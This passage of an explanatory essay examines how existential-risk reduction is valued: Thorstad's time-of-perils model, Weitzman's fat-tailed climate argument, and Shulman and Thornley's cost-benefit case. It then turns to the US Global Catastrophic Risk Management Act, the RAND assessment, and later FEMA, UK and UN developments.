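Thorstad tried more generous assumptions. If successive centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 20% and 50v when r is 0.2%. People who think the present risk is low therefore have more reason to value the cut. If an action instead reduced the risk in every future century by 10%, and every century were worth v, it would be worth only about 0.56v when r is 20%.

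### If the danger soon falls

The result changes if humanity is living through a dangerous period that will end. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × fv(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, which can be enormous when s is small. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut when r is 20%.

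| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(In one sentence Thorstad gives 160v for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table both give 16v.) The values are large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety, whatever anyone does now.

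Thorstad doubts that the danger will end this way. If new technology has made the present century dangerous, more powerful technology could make later ones worse. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts lack detail. He notes that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. A world government would therefore have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as each of those countries, and so at most about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk.

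The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued more precisely that societies should spend a growing share of their resources on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, which some people consider the most likely route to safety.

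*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Such uncertainty greatly weakens Thorstad's conclusion. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but sees a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two centuries, should value a 10% cut at 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 160v, or about 16v. The value would stay near 0.1v only if that person were almost certain that humanity will never become safe.

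Thorstad is right that a high present risk doesn't by itself make prevention astronomically valuable. That conclusion also depends on a belief about the distant future, and there is little evidence for or against that belief. His lower figure of 0.1v is still large, since it equals a tenth of the value of everything that happens to humanity in a century.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that the expected loss from climate change could be infinite even without counting a vast future. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people, and that its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If climate damage could make people that poor, the harm from worse outcomes might rise faster than their probability falls.

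Suppose that every 3°C of warming halves consumption, and halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Suppose also that warming has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a temperature rise twice as large is only one-eighth as likely.

| Warming | Chance relative to 3°C | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6°C | 1/8 | 16 | 2 |
| 12°C | 1/64 | 256 | 4 |
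| 24°C | 1/512 | 65,536 | 128 |
| 48°C | 1/4,096 | 4.3 billion | About 1 million |

The last column falls at first and then grows without end, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. On these assumptions, people today should give up almost everything to provide a little more for the worst case. A steeper power law would only delay the growth, because an exponential rise eventually overtakes any power-law fall. Weitzman also showed that even if the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, having to estimate its width from limited data makes the forecast fat-tailed.

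The infinite expected loss in Weitzman's theorem comes entirely from extreme cases such as 48°C of warming, which nobody expects. The expected loss becomes finite if extinction is treated as a large but finite loss, since no loss can be greater than that. Weitzman accepted this, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the size chosen for that loss. Infinite expected losses also can't help set priorities, because if climate change, AI and engineered pathogens all have them, the calculation can't rank the three. The theorem is more useful as a warning against planning only for the most likely amount of warming than as a reason to put climate change first.

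### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley apply the United States government's ordinary cost-benefit rules to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, without appealing to the distant future or to infinite losses.

They start from Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

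They propose a ten-year programme that would include vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

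They price those lives using what American officials call the *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation used $7 million as its lowest figure for 2021. At that price, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to living Americans. The programme therefore passes the test even without counting the benefits to foreigners and future generations.

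The estimated reduction in risk has much weaker support than the rest. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The programme would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.06 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the risk they assume. But if the true risk is a tenth as large, as the superforecasters' low estimates suggest it might be, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even.

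The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such a pandemic happens about once a century, reducing its yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley also give a political reason for leaving future generations out of the main argument. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future people might tax its citizens heavily to build underground colonies, and voters would reject it. They think ordinary cost-benefit rules would achieve almost as large a reduction in existential risk. The main exception is refuges to help survivors rebuild, which would do little for most people now alive. Governments could fund these as much as voters were willing to pay.

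### The American assessment

The United States Congress took a step towards such planning with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. The Act requires a report on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year of that date and every ten years afterwards. It also requires officials to update federal emergency plans with a strategy for protecting civilians in catastrophic incidents. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the Act counts only human extinction as an existential risk, so a permanent tyranny would not qualify.

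The first assessment, which Willis and colleagues wrote at RAND, appeared in late October 2024, about ten months late.

| Threat | Likelihood in the assessment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescopes |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
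| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones |
| Super-eruptions | Once in about 15,000 years | Good on past eruptions, limited on their global effects |

They judged that the overall risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade. Only the risks from asteroids and volcanoes seemed likely to stay the same or fall.

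The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, including separate estimates of likelihood, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. They argued that the evidence was too thin for several threats, and that even structured expert interviews would probably not fix this for new or poorly understood risks. They also thought comparing such different processes by probability alone would hide more than it revealed.

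Instead, they answered the same questions about every threat: how it could lead to disaster, what harm would follow, how good the evidence was and what people could do about it. They considered damage to ecosystems, social order and human capabilities as well as deaths. They had high confidence that people could recover from a lesser disaster, medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from a catastrophe, and low confidence about recovery from the collapse of civilisation.

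They also distinguished uncertainty that research could reduce, as with asteroid orbits, from uncertainty that it can't, as with the chance of nuclear war. (They call the first "aleatory" and the second "epistemic", the reverse of normal usage.) They recommended detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, more research where it could become adequate, and flexible strategies where it never will.

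This is a reasonable way to find useful precautions, but it helps much less in deciding how to divide a budget among the six threats. The assessment would have been more useful for setting priorities if it had included wide ranges alongside its judgements of the evidence.

### What governments have done since

The future of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which shares responsibility for these assessments, became uncertain. In May 2026, a council appointed by President Trump declared it "time to close the chapter on FEMA" and proposed a leaner replacement, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*. The council wanted states to take more responsibility, and proposed raising by more than 50% the level of damage at which they qualify for federal aid, according to WSKG's *A Trump council recommends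 overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). Many of the changes need Congress's approval. A House committee had passed its own bill to reform disaster management in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026, according to Davidson's *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (2026).

Giving states more responsibility may work for floods and tornadoes, because unaffected states can send help, but in a global catastrophe every state would need help at once. The next assessment under the Act is not due until about 2033, a long time to wait for new estimates of the risk from AI or engineered pathogens.

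Britain has done the most on AI. It created its AI safety institute and hosted the first international summit on the subject in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration. But its National Risk Register, the government's main public list of dangers, covers only the next two to five years. A risk of 1% per century is 0.05% over five years, so even a serious threat of extinction can look negligible on such a list. Researchers have urged governments to assess national risks over longer periods and to consult the public and outside experts more widely.

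The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* argues that no government has yet made a systematic effort to understand these risks, and recommends the American Act as a model. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which explicitly mentions existential risks but is not legally binding. The UN's scientific panel on nuclear war will cover only one of the six threats in the American assessment.
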